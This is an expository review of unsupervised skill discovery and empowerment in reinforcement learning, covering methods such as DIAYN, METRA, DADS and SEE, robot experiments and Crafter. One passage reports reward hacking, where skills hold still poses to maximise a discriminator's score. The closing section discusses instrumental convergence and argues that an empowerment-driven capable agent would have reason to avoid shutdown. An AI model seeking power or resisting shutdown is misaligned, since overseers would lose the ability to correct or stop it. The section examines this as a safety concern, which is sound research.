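An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned how often to choose each skill. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged "half cheetah", it soon chose only a handful of skills. It chose the more distinctive skills more often, so they got more of the training. Fixing the probability of choosing each skill prevents this.

DIAYN also adds a small reward for random actions. The idea is that a skill can act randomly and remain recognisable only if it stays far from the states that other skills visit. In simulation, the half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along curved paths, but never in a straight line. A second policy could complete a hurdles course by choosing a new cheetah skill every ten steps.

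### Why still poses can earn full reward

The reward depends on whether the discriminator can tell the skills apart, not on how different they are. If a robot holds one foreleg at eight slightly different angles and the discriminator can read the angle, each pose earns 2.08 nats, the most that eight different gaits could earn. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) points out that *I*(*S*;*Z*) = *I*(*f*(*S*);*Z*) for any invertible function *f*. Shrinking every movement to a thousandth of its size therefore leaves the reward unchanged, as long as the sensors can still resolve the differences.

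*CIC* (2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that has four skills in a grid of 100 cells. If each skill goes to a different neighbouring cell, the discriminator can identify all four perfectly, so the mutual information is at its maximum even though the agent has visited only four cells.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that skills can be told apart even when they differ only slightly, so they also rewarded random actions to make the skills spread out. This works in a grid, because an agent that acts randomly cannot stay in one cell. They show that a nearly optimal solution there divides the cells into equal regions and has each skill wander over its own. Random actions probably do less to spread out the skills of a robot with many joints, because small random motor commands may leave its pose easy to recognise.

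Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that DIAYN taught the simulated ant only to take up various postures on the spot. They argue that poses are easier to learn than gaits and satisfy the objective equally well. Their ant used continuous skill codes, whereas the ant that walked in 2018 used a fixed set of discrete ones, which may explain part of the difference. *COLLIE* (2026) still lists static behaviours as a weakness of these objectives, and relies on human guidance to direct exploration.

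### METRA and distance measured in time

One solution is to reward the distance a skill covers. Park, Choi and colleagues started from a variant in which the discriminator guesses the code from the first and last states of an episode. Let φ be a network that turns a state into a short list of numbers, and let the guess be the displacement φ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) − φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) with a Gaussian error. Up to a constant, the reward is then

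$$-\tfrac12\|z-(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\|^2=(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^{\top}z-\tfrac12\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|^2-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

The first term on the right rewards movement in the direction of the code, and the second penalises large displacements. They dropped the second. To prevent φ from inflating its outputs, they required that the distance between two outputs never exceed the distance between the corresponding states. A large displacement then requires a large change in the robot's state.

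This depends on how one measures the distance between states. With camera images, a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a step forward does. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore measure distance by travel time, the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from one state to the other. In practice, the algorithm requires φ to move by at most 1 between successive states. The reward at each step is

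$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le 1$$

Suppose *z* has length 1. A full-length step in its direction earns 1, a step at 60 degrees to it earns 0.5, and reversing a step cancels its reward. The rewards for an episode add up to the displacement along *z*, which cannot exceed the travel time between the first and last states. A robot that needs ten steps to reach a pose can earn at most 10 for it, however long it holds the pose. Walking for 200 steps can earn up to 200 if there is no quicker way to reach the same place.

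However, METRA no longer maximises mutual information. It replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the definition of mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the states are. The reward still comes only from the agent's own signals and contains no task, but it is no longer purely informational.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and tasks. Only METRA learned varied locomotion for a quadruped and a humanoid from 64×64-pixel camera images. The researchers coloured the floor so that the images showed where the robot was. Methods that rewarded any unfamiliar state did poorly even with the simpler ant, because its joint angles and positions can combine in practically endless ways.

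METRA has its own bias, towards speed. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Periodic Skill Discovery* that maximising distance gives a robot no reason to vary its rhythm. Their method maps states onto a circle and rewards the robot for completing a loop in a chosen number of steps. In simulation, it produced gaits with different periods, and combining it with METRA gave more varied behaviour than either method alone.

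### Twenty hours on a real robot

Real robots had learned skills in this way before METRA. The method was DADS, from *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019), which maximises *I*(*s′*;*z*|*s*), the information that the code carries about the next state when the current one is known. Instead of a discriminator, it trains a forward model for skills, *q*(*s′*|*s*,*z*), and the reward is approximately

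$$r=\ln q(s'|s,z)-\ln\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'|s,z_i)$$

where the *z*<sub>i</sub> are other codes drawn at random. The reward is high when the next state was predictable under the current code and unlikely under the others. Like predictive information, it favours variety and predictability together, but here the variety has to come from the choice of code.

Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, made the method up to four times as efficient by reusing earlier experience. They then trained D'Kitty, a small quadruped with 12 motors, in a walled area four metres square. The robot collected around 300,000 samples in about 20 hours over three days, including maintenance.

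D'Kitty learned to stay upright within the first hour and then moved about almost randomly for several more. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but little control over direction. By 16 hours it could walk reliably in several directions, using two different gaits. The researchers think the cables and harness encouraged this variety by holding the robot back. In 20 trials with randomly chosen skills, it covered an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once. Without further training, a planner could also use the forward model to choose a sequence of skills that took the robot to a goal.

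The forward model received only the robot's horizontal position, measured by five motion-capture cameras. Changing pose on the spot hardly changes position, so the robot gets little reward for holding different still poses, but this choice also steers the algorithm towards locomotion. Episodes ended if the robot tilted by more than 25 degrees, which encouraged it to stay upright. People also set the robot back on its feet when needed, tightened its screws and replaced motors. As it learned to travel, they removed a second robot to avoid collisions, enlarged the area and shortened the episodes.

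### Dividing the robot's state into factors

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues describe those early skills as fairly simple and marred by unwanted movements in *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025). They trained a larger quadruped, ANYmal-D, entirely in simulation and then ran the learned policy on the real robot. A user first divides the robot's state into factors, such as position, heading rate, height and tilt. Each factor gets its own part of the code and its own reward, from either METRA or DIAYN.

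METRA suits position, because a robot can keep moving away from where it started. It suits tilt less well, because a robot cannot go on tilting without falling over. DIAYN needs only a set of distinguishable values, so it can work within a limited range. The total reward is

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i r_i+\lambda_{N+1}r_{\text{style}}+r_{\text{reg}}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the skill reward for factor *i*. The style reward favours standing still in a stable posture, with the body level and 0.55 metres above the ground. The last term contains penalties, for instance for exceeding torque or joint limits, which apply to every skill. The weights λ vary at random during training and are an input to the policy, so an operator can later decide how strongly each factor counts.

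The method also uses the robot's symmetry to generate extra versions of each recorded movement, swapping left and right, front and back, or both, and changing the skill code to match. It changes the code several times within an episode so that the robot learns to respond to new commands, because otherwise the robot tended to keep doing whatever it had started with. METRA also favors fast movement, so later in training the method switches to a variant in which the length of the code sets the speed.

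The policy ran on the real ANYmal-D without further training. An operator could combine skills by setting parts of the code separately, for example to make the robot walk while pitching or turn while crouching. This demonstration is good evidence that the skills transfer, but it has no success rates, and all the measurements come from simulation.

The main comparison was a navigation task on rough ground. The robot had 30 seconds to reach a random point up to 15 metres away and face a given direction. A second policy, which did receive a task reward, chose among the skills. For comparison, the researchers gave the same kind of policy a walking controller trained on a hand-tuned reward for following commanded speeds. The table also shows how widely the skills varied in position and heading rate, measured as the standard deviation of their average states:

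| Source of the walking behaviour | Variety in position | Variety in heading rate | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DIAYN reward for both factors | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| One METRA reward for both factors | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Separate DIAYN rewards | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| Separate METRA rewards | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading rate | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |
| Controller with hand-tuned reward | – | – | 87% |

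Only the mixed version had a good deal of variety in both factors, though it did not have the most in either, and its performance came close to that of the hand-tuned controller. With the mixed version, the robot ran out of time more often (19% of episodes against 8%) but hit its body on something less often (1% against 5%). The reported spread in the success rate is more than 40 percentage points for both, so the experiment cannot establish which is better. A policy that set the joint positions directly, without any skills, almost never reached the goal.

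The style reward cut the share of steps with unwanted thigh contact from 4.04% to 0.03%. It also raised the agreement between the commanded direction and the actual movement from 0.27 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. A preference for a safe posture therefore seems to have helped the robot learn distinct skills as well as protecting it. Symmetry made the skills easier for people to interpret, since the robot turned equally well in both directions, but it did not speed up learning and it lowered the scores for METRA factors.

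The method did much worse when a skill required several stages. Cathomen and colleagues added a 10-kilogram box to the simulation and made its pose one of the factors. The robot rarely learned to walk to the box first, and when it pushed the box, it tended to ram it. Rewarding unfamiliar states did not help, because they became familiar before the robot had discovered what it could do with the box. The robot also failed to learn to avoid obstacles. When the researchers made foot positions a factor, symmetry suppressed foot lifting, and without it the robot learned to lift only one leg.

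### One hundred skills and three discriminators

Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, address the problem of still poses without giving up mutual information. Their method, MOD-Skill, trained 100 skills for a Unitree A1, a quadruped with 12 motorised joints. It uses three discriminators. One sees the body's linear and angular velocity, another sees the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the last sees the joint angles and speeds. The reward is the average of their separate scores:

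$$r=\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\ln q_i(z|o_i)-\ln p(z)$$

where *o*<sub>i</sub> is what discriminator *i* observes. With 100 skills, the maximum is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Suppose the robot learns 100 different still poses. A single discriminator that sees everything can identify them from the joint angles and give full reward. With three discriminators, the one that sees only velocity can do no better than chance and contributes nothing. Even if the other two identify every pose, the reward is at most two thirds of 4.61, or 3.07 nats. To earn more, the skills must also differ in how the body moves.

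To test this, Cui and colleagues compared MOD-Skill with three versions that had a single discriminator. They ran each skill for 20 seconds in simulation and recorded linear velocity, angular velocity and the direction of gravity. They then divided the range of each recorded dimension into 50 bins and counted how many the skills visited. Coverage is the average share of bins visited:

| What the discriminators saw | Coverage |
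|---|---|
| One: velocities | 42.9% |
| One: velocities and gravity direction | 49.6% |
| One: velocities, gravity direction and joints | 22.2% |
| Three: the same signals, divided between them | 58.7% |

With the discriminator that received every input, the reward rose fastest but coverage was by far the lowest, because in most skills the robot stood still in a different pose. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. The result also suggests that adding more codes does not solve the problem, since the robot had 100.

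Three discriminators improved on the best single one by 9.1 percentage points, the 18.3% relative gain that Cui and colleagues report. They give no margin of error. The measure also favours their design somewhat, because it leaves out joint angles, which is where still poses differ most. Because it treats each dimension separately, it cannot show whether the robot combined, for example, fast walking with sharp turns.

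The policy network has six parts, called experts, and the algorithm forces their outputs to be independent. Cui and colleagues say this makes learning more efficient, citing a reward that rose faster than with an ordinary network. This evidence calls for caution, because in their own experiment with the all-seeing discriminator, the reward rose fast but the skills varied very little. The learned skills also ran on a real A1, again as a demonstration without measured success rates.

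### Skill discovery as exploration for a task

A large set of skills is of limited use if none of them can get a robot over an obstacle. Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, therefore combined a skill reward with a simple task reward, mainly for moving forward at a target speed:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{div}}$$

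Zahedi and colleagues had kept the weight in such a sum constant, but here the algorithm learns λ, aiming only to improve the task reward. Let *g*<sub>task</sub> and *g*<sub>div</sub> be the directions in which the two rewards would change the policy's parameters. The weight changes roughly in proportion to

$$g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{div}}$$

so it rises when both rewards favour similar changes and falls when they conflict. In a leaping task, it started at 10 and gradually declined. The robot learned faster and ended up performing better than with any of four constant weights between 0.01 and 10.

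In simulation, an A1 learned to leap over gaps, climb onto platforms and crawl under barriers. Combining the task reward with METRA's skill reward worked better than using either reward alone or a bonus for unfamiliar states. It also worked better than a combination with DIAYN, which Rho and colleagues attribute to DIAYN rewarding skills that differ only slightly. After fine-tuning with noise and varied physical conditions, a real A1 leaped over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under a barrier 27 centimetres high.

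The variety largely disappeared as the robot mastered its task. In the leaping task, 43% of randomly chosen codes succeeded at an early checkpoint and 97% at a late one, because the codes had converged on similar behaviour. Rho and colleagues call this "positive collapse" and welcome it, since an operator no longer has to search for a code that works. It is a loss for open-ended learning, because the robot ends up with one good solution instead of a repertoire.

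The researchers' hardest test, done in simulation, was for the robot to run at a wall, kick off it and land. The task reward was based on a path drawn by a person, and with that reward alone the robot crashed its back into the wall. It succeeded once they added a skill reward for varying the orientation of its body.

### How far the robots discovered their skills

In all four projects with real robots, people decided in which respects the skills should differ:

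| Project | What the skill reward could see | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, D'Kitty | Horizontal position | Camera tracking, a tilt limit, resets and repairs |
| Cathomen and colleagues, ANYmal-D | Chosen factors, such as position and heading rate | A reward type for each factor, symmetry, a style reward, penalties, and terrain that became harder as the robot travelled farther |
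| Cui and colleagues, A1 | Velocity, gravity direction and joints, in three groups | A standard pose to start from, and penalties for collisions, vertical speed and high torque |
| Rho and colleagues, A1 | Height, forward speed or orientation, depending on the task | A task reward, information about the obstacle and, for the wall jump, a path |

A reward for varying horizontal position would not count as intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's standard, because the reward depends on what the sensor channel represents. D'Kitty's position also came from cameras on the walls, although the robot received it as an input.

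D'Kitty learned to coordinate its 12 motors and to use two gaits without being told how to do either. A reward for varying position, like a reward for speed, does not specify a gait, but it produces movement in many directions from a single training process. METRA's results in simulation show that a robot can learn to travel without anyone selecting position as the relevant quantity, provided its sensors reveal where it is.

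It is less clear that skill discovery saves much work in writing rewards. Cathomen and colleagues' style reward and penalties contain 15 hand-weighted terms, many of which would also appear in an ordinary walking reward. They list the remaining design decisions as a limitation, and Cui and colleagues also hope to rely less on expert knowledge. The saving is greatest when a user wants many variations on walking, because the same 15 terms serve all of them. Choosing the right factor was not enough for box pushing, and Cathomen and colleagues conclude that the robot would need further guidance or a different intrinsic objective.

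## Empowerment in Crafter, ball and block worlds

Skill-discovery methods usually train every skill from much the same starting position, so a robot that begins far from a box rarely learns to do anything with it. Empowerment, which measures how much control a state offers, gives a reason to prefer some positions to others. But calculating it exactly is practical only in small worlds, and neural estimates had worked mainly in simple ones such as the pendulum. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines skill discovery with empowerment. It uses skills to measure a state's empowerment and trains a second policy to reach states with more of it.

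### Potential and effective empowerment

Suppose a robot stands where four corridors meet and could reliably walk down any of them. Its choice of corridor can give at most log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits, of information about its later position. This maximum is its potential empowerment, which is a property of the place. Its effective empowerment also depends on what it has learned, so if it has learned to use only two of the corridors, its effective empowerment is 1 bit.

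Let *Z* be the code that selects a skill, and *S*<sub>+</sub> a state the agent reaches later. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\,|\,S_0=s_0)$$

Each skill is a policy that reacts to what the agent senses, unlike the fixed action sequences in the 2005 definition.

As in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, a random delay replaces the fixed horizon. The chance that *S*<sub>+</sub> is the state *k* steps later is

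$$P(\Delta=k)=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

which gives an average delay of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Ji and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for simulated robots, an average of 100 steps, and to 0.95 for a survival game, an average of 20. States reached soon after the start count most, but there is no sharp cut-off.

No algorithm can try every possible set of skills, so the effective empowerment of an agent's current skills serves as a lower bound on its potential empowerment. A place where the agent has not practised will therefore tend to look less empowering than it is.

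### Two policies and a classifier

The algorithm is called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". One policy carries out skills, and the other, the potential policy, moves the agent to a good place to start them. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the potential policy for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. Draw a random code and run the corresponding skill for the rest of the episode, which is another 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in the game.
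3. Train a classifier to identify the code from an earlier and a later state.
4. Reward the skill policy for reaching states from which the classifier can identify the code.
5. Estimate the empowerment of a state by drawing eight random codes and averaging the reward that the agent expects to earn with each of those skills from there.
6. Use this estimate as the potential policy's reward.

Each skill starts where the potential policy has taken the agent, so the agent practises them in the places it is learning to seek. Better skills improve the estimate of how much control those places offer.

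The classifier comes from contrastive successor features, a skill-learning method that Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Can a MISL Fly?* As in METRA, a network φ summarises each state, and a code *z*, which is a direction of length 1, scores highly when the agent has moved in that direction:

$$f(s,s_+,z)=\frac{z^{\top}\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s)\big)}{0.1}$$

The algorithm trains the classifier contrastively. It gives the classifier a pair of states and many codes, only one of which was running, and adjusts φ so that this code scores highest.

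The skill policy then earns

$$r=f(s_0,s',z)-\lambda\ln\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(s_0,s',z_j)}$$

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state in which the skill began and *s′* is the state it has just reached. The sum covers *K* = 1,024 codes, one of them the real one. With λ = 1 the reward equals ln(*Kp*), where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives the real code. A classifier that is only guessing yields 0. A probability of one half yields ln 512, or 6.24 nats, and certainty yields 6.93. As with DIAYN, the average is a lower bound on mutual information.

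The first term closely resembles the reward in METRA, whose designers presented their method as a departure from mutual information. Zheng and colleagues dispute this, showing that METRA's objective for training φ is approximately a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, and that its policy reward is such a bound with one term left out. The missing term, which corresponds to the second term above, grows when the agent moves far in φ, whichever code is running, so it discourages exploration. Across six simulated control tasks, their simpler method performed about as well as METRA.

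Leaving this term out of SEE's reward encourages exploration, but the rewards then no longer add up to a bound on empowerment. Ji and colleagues therefore keep λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raise it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and leave it there for the rest.

The SEE paper also proves that alternating between training the classifier and improving the skills never lowers the mutual information from a given starting state. The proof assumes a perfect classifier and exact policy improvement. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption, so the support for SEE comes from its experiments.

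### An ant, a ball and three blocks

The first tests used a simulated four-legged ant in a walled arena with a ball, and a simulated robotic gripper that started some distance from three cubes in the corner of its play area. The ant was trained twice, once with a classifier that received all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, and once with a classifier that received only the ball's position. The gripper's classifier received only the positions of the cubes.

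For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained agents with two older neural estimates of empowerment. VIM is Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende's method from 2015, and LatentGCE is a later method that uses a learned linear channel much like the one Zhao and colleagues used for the pendulum. The table describes where the potential policies took each agent:

| World | SEE | VIM | LatentGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
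| Ant, everything counts | Walked to the centre of the arena and stayed | Barely moved | Barely moved |
| Ant, only the ball counts | Walked to the ball | Barely moved | Sometimes reached the ball, but kicked it into a corner |
| Gripper, only the cubes count | Moved behind the cubes and stayed | Disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them | Disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them |

The ant prefers the centre because its skills sent it in many directions from there, which is also why the agent in a walled grid moved away from the walls. When only the ball counted, the skills kicked or dribbled the ball in different directions, and the gripper's skills knocked the cubes about in a similar way. A ball stuck in a corner can go in fewer directions, so LatentGCE's kicks probably reduced the agent's control.

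These results are good evidence that SEE works in all three worlds, but weaker evidence that the ideas behind VIM and LatentGCE don't. VIM has no public code and LatentGCE's is incomplete, so Ji and colleagues had to write much of both themselves. They also limited VIM to a horizon of 30 steps because it was unstable. In a preliminary test, LatentGCE correctly identified a pendulum's upright position as the most empowered, but VIM failed even this test.

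### Crafter without a score

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The player sees a small part of a randomly generated map. They have to eat, drink and sleep, and can gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. The game records 22 achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to build a crafting table and a table to make tools.

Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter with the same rules. The agent received 1,345 numbers describing what it could see and what it was carrying, and chose among 17 actions. It was given no information about the game's 22 achievements, which the researchers counted only to evaluate it. After a billion steps, it unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode in tests on 128 new worlds, averaged over five training runs.

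The best earlier result from an intrinsic drive was about 5.5, by the method of Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. This method also trains a contrastive network, but rewards the agent for actions whose later consequences the network finds hard to identify. If the network were perfect, the expected reward for action *a* in state *s* would be

$$H(S_f|s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(s_f)\big]$$

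where *S*<sub>f</sub> is a future state. The first term favours actions that can lead to many different futures, and the second favours futures the agent has often visited before. On average, this reward equals minus the mutual information between the present and the future, so it is close to the reverse of predictive information. It still outperformed three well-known bonuses for novelty or prediction error. A varied future seems to matter more in Crafter than one that follows predictably from the present.

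SEE outperforms this method partly because it trained on more experience. Ji and colleagues say the amount of training was equal, but for every step they counted, the simulator ran another 0.9 steps to train the classifier. By the billionth counted step, SEE had used nearly twice as much simulated experience, and its full runs lasted 2 billion steps.

Neither score is close to mastery. In *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023), a standard agent failed to learn to collect a diamond, defeat a zombie, make an iron pickaxe, or make an iron sword, even with the game's own rewards. Intrinsic rewards may also add little when task rewards are available. *Craftax* (2024) tested several exploration bonuses in a larger version of the game. None improved on the task reward alone, and one made the agent significantly worse, possibly because the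 game already gives rewards often enough to learn from.

### Tools, shelters and survival

In one episode, the potential policy spent its 100 steps collecting wood, building a crafting table and making a wooden sword. The researchers then ran several skills from that point, which led the agent to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it. The estimated empowerment rose as the agent gathered materials, because it could do more with them, and fell as the skills used them up.

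Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which Ji and colleagues call building a house. Agents also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. Seeking empowerment leads agents to survive because a dead agent can't control anything. The researchers also trained an agent with a reward for each step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to craft, so the crafting is not just a by-product of trying to stay alive.

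The main examples of resource gathering, shelter building and survival come from a single training run. Pictures from the other four runs also show agents placing blocks and other objects, but the researchers selected these episodes and don't report how often agents built anything like a shelter. Achievements rose across all five runs, which is much stronger evidence for gathering and tool use than the pictures are for shelter building.

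Salge and colleagues' agents had already built bridges and shelters, but they used an exact model of a small world. SEE learned its behaviour by trial and error in a much larger world that it could only partly see.

### What the agent is supposed to control

In Crafter, the classifier's only input was the agent's inventory. Ji and colleagues excluded health, hunger and thirst because an agent could show control over them by harming itself. For example, one skill might lower its health and another might preserve it.

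This choice makes the drive similar to what the test measures. The inventory consists of 12 numbers for materials and tools, and 12 of the game's 22 achievements are for collecting a material or making a tool. Several others, such as placing a table, use up something in the inventory. Rewarding the agent for being able to change its inventory in many ways is therefore likely to raise the achievement count. The reward doesn't specify how to obtain anything or in what order, so the agent still had to discover that it needs wood to make a table and a table to make tools. But the score would be better evidence for a general drive if the classifier's input had included everything the agent could see.

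The ant shows the effect of such a choice more clearly. When everything counted towards empowerment, it walked to the centre of the arena and did not need to touch the ball, but it learned to play with the ball when only the ball counted. Its interest in the ball therefore came from the researchers' choice of what to count. Similarly, Klyubin and colleagues' grid agent valued a box only if it could sense where the box was.

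### Which parts of the method mattered

Ji and colleagues tested the main design choices by changing them one at a time, with three training runs for each variant. When they trained the two policies in separate episodes instead of running them one after the other, the agent still learned skills, but the potential policy became unreliable. The potential policy ended far from the centre of the arena and from the cubes, and unlocked few achievements in Crafter.

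Another choice is which pairs of states the classifier should see. Empowerment is the information that the code carries about the future once the starting state is known. If the classifier sees pairs from any point during a skill, it measures a joint quantity instead:

$$I(Z;S_0,S_+)=I(Z;S_0)+I(Z;S_+|S_0)$$

The first term is zero when the algorithm draws a random code but nonzero later, because an ant that is already some way north has probably been following a code for going north. The joint version therefore credits the agent with information that its earlier movement already revealed.

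The conditional version avoids this error but worked badly for the ant when all 42 numbers in its state counted. The classifier learned to recognise tiny differences from the starting state, so the estimated information was high although the ant hardly moved. SEE therefore uses the joint version for the robots and adds a little noise to the states during the classifier's training to hide very small differences. For Crafter, SEE uses the conditional version, copying the game state where a skill begins and running new skills from the copy. This is easy in a simulator but impossible with a physical robot.

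Ji and colleagues also tested a more flexible classifier, replacing the difference φ(*s*<sub>+</sub>) − φ(*s*) with a network that took both states at once. When only the ball counted, the skills learned with this classifier moved the ball to 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for the normal version. When everything counted, the flexible classifier gave higher estimates of empowerment but worse behaviour.

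In Crafter, agents with λ kept at 0 throughout unlocked the most achievements, more than 9 per episode, although their reward was no longer an estimate of empowerment. Agents with λ set to 1 from the start unlocked far fewer. The joint version also scored well, even though its empowerment estimate collapsed.

In these tests, a higher empowerment estimate did not reliably lead to more interesting behaviour. Much of SEE's success seems to depend on a classifier that rewards large, sustained changes, which is also what made METRA work. The potential policy still contributes because, unlike skill discovery, it learns to bring the agent to places where its skills are useful.

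### Children, adults and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 children and 24 adults with artificial agents in Crafter. The children were at least eight years old (average 9.4). Participants watched a short video explaining the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers had simplified the game slightly, for example by removing five advanced actions, so the scores are not directly comparable with SEE's.

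They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps, with 13 runs of each. NovelD earned a reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations, and APT earned one for visiting varied states. The third agent earned an extrinsic reward for achievements and staying healthy. Adults outperformed NovelD and APT on every measure of exploration. The agent with the extrinsic reward unlocked about as many achievements per episode as the adults, but agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

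Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from the recordings of each player:

- **Entropy** measured how varied the player's states were. A state consisted of the object in front of the player, the inventory and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy.
- **Information gain** measured how new the player's actions were. Trying an action in a given state for the *N*th time added ln(1 + *N*) − ln *N*, which is 0.69 nats the first time and 0.10 the tenth. The researchers averaged this over all the steps in an episode.
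- **Empowerment** measured how much the player's next action could determine the next state. They estimated it from the outcomes the player had experienced, using the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and added up the values for all states.

Children and adults with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. The researchers suggest that a player can get high information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. They therefore propose that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

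The correlations do not show that people were seeking variety or control. The inventory is part of the state, so a player who makes a new tool enters new states, which tends to raise entropy and adds states to the empowerment total. A player who only wanted to build things would show the same pattern. The sample was also small, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before, so many already knew how to use wood.

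We can learn little about empowerment as a drive from these agents, because none of them pursued it. APT had the lowest entropy of the three trained agents, although its reward was meant to increase entropy. It may therefore have performed poorly because it failed to increase entropy, rather than because entropy is a poor drive.

Unexpectedly, among ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting wood, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues treat this as preliminary. If it holds up, children may explore well partly because they set themselves goals, which none of the three measures captures directly.

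### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

A robot can also start with recordings of other robots or of its own earlier behaviour. SEE cannot learn from such recordings alone, because its classifier needs a record of which skill was running. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from recordings that contain only states and actions.

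Their method learns 50 skills without carrying any of them out. For each skill *z*, a network predicts how likely the agent would be to visit a state *s*<sub>+</sub> in the future, giving less weight to more distant visits. This probability satisfies

$$p^z(s_+|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(s_+=s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^z(s_+|s')\big]$$

The first term counts the present state, and the second counts everything that follows from the next state *s′*. The network can learn this relation from single recorded steps, even if different behaviours produced them. A policy then adjusts each skill to make the 50 predicted futures as easy to tell apart as possible, while staying fairly close to the recorded actions. The estimate of empowerment is the mutual information between the skill and its predicted future.

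The researchers add a little noise, as Jung and colleagues did for the pendulum, but here to every action. Without the noise, the mutual information in a deterministic world would be γ ln 50 almost everywhere, or about 3.87 nats at γ = 0.99.

The resulting maps look sensible, though Garg and colleagues could judge them only by intuition because nobody can calculate the true values in such worlds. In a simulated maze, empowerment was highest where corridors met and lowest in dead ends. In another maze, it dropped at the entrances to teleporters, which send the agent to a random exit. In a recording of an ant with a ball, empowerment rose as the ant approached the ball, fell sharply when the ant kicked it away and rose again as the ant caught up. A robot arm's empowerment fell while the arm was carrying a cube, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it. The researchers also adapted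 four existing estimators to the same recordings, but only one reproduced these patterns, and only roughly.

The method can fail if the recordings lack variety. In one dataset, almost every ant near the ball was dribbling it. When the algorithm kept the skills too close to the recorded actions, all the skills dribbled too, and the map showed low empowerment at the ball instead of a peak. Loosening the constraint by a factor of ten restored the peak.

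Garg and colleagues then used the estimate to help new agents explore. An agent rewarded for empowerment at every step might stay in the first high-empowerment state it finds, as the upright pendulum did. Their bonus therefore depends on the highest empowerment reached in an episode, so the agent can move on without losing it. The weight on the bonus also falls to zero halfway through training, much as Zahedi and colleagues had recommended for predictive information.

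The bonus sped up learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, including moving a cube and finding goals in a maze. It made little difference in the other four, including both datasets for pushing a ball to a goal, where the empowerment map had looked particularly convincing. The researchers chose the best weight separately for each combination, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on a new task.

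### Why survival and resource gathering worry safety researchers

Surviving, gathering resources and keeping options open are also the behaviours that many safety researchers fear in much more capable systems. Their main argument is instrumental convergence. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains it, survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may pursue both. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalises the argument, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Shutdown is the clearest loss of power because the agent can't reach any other state from it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the resulting argument that such agents would tend to avoid being switched off.

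Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, notes that critics object to the theorems' assumptions about which goals are likely. This objection is weaker for an empowerment-driven agent, which seeks control whatever other goals it has. The agents in Crafter are harmless, but the same drive that gives them a reason to avoid zombies would give a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

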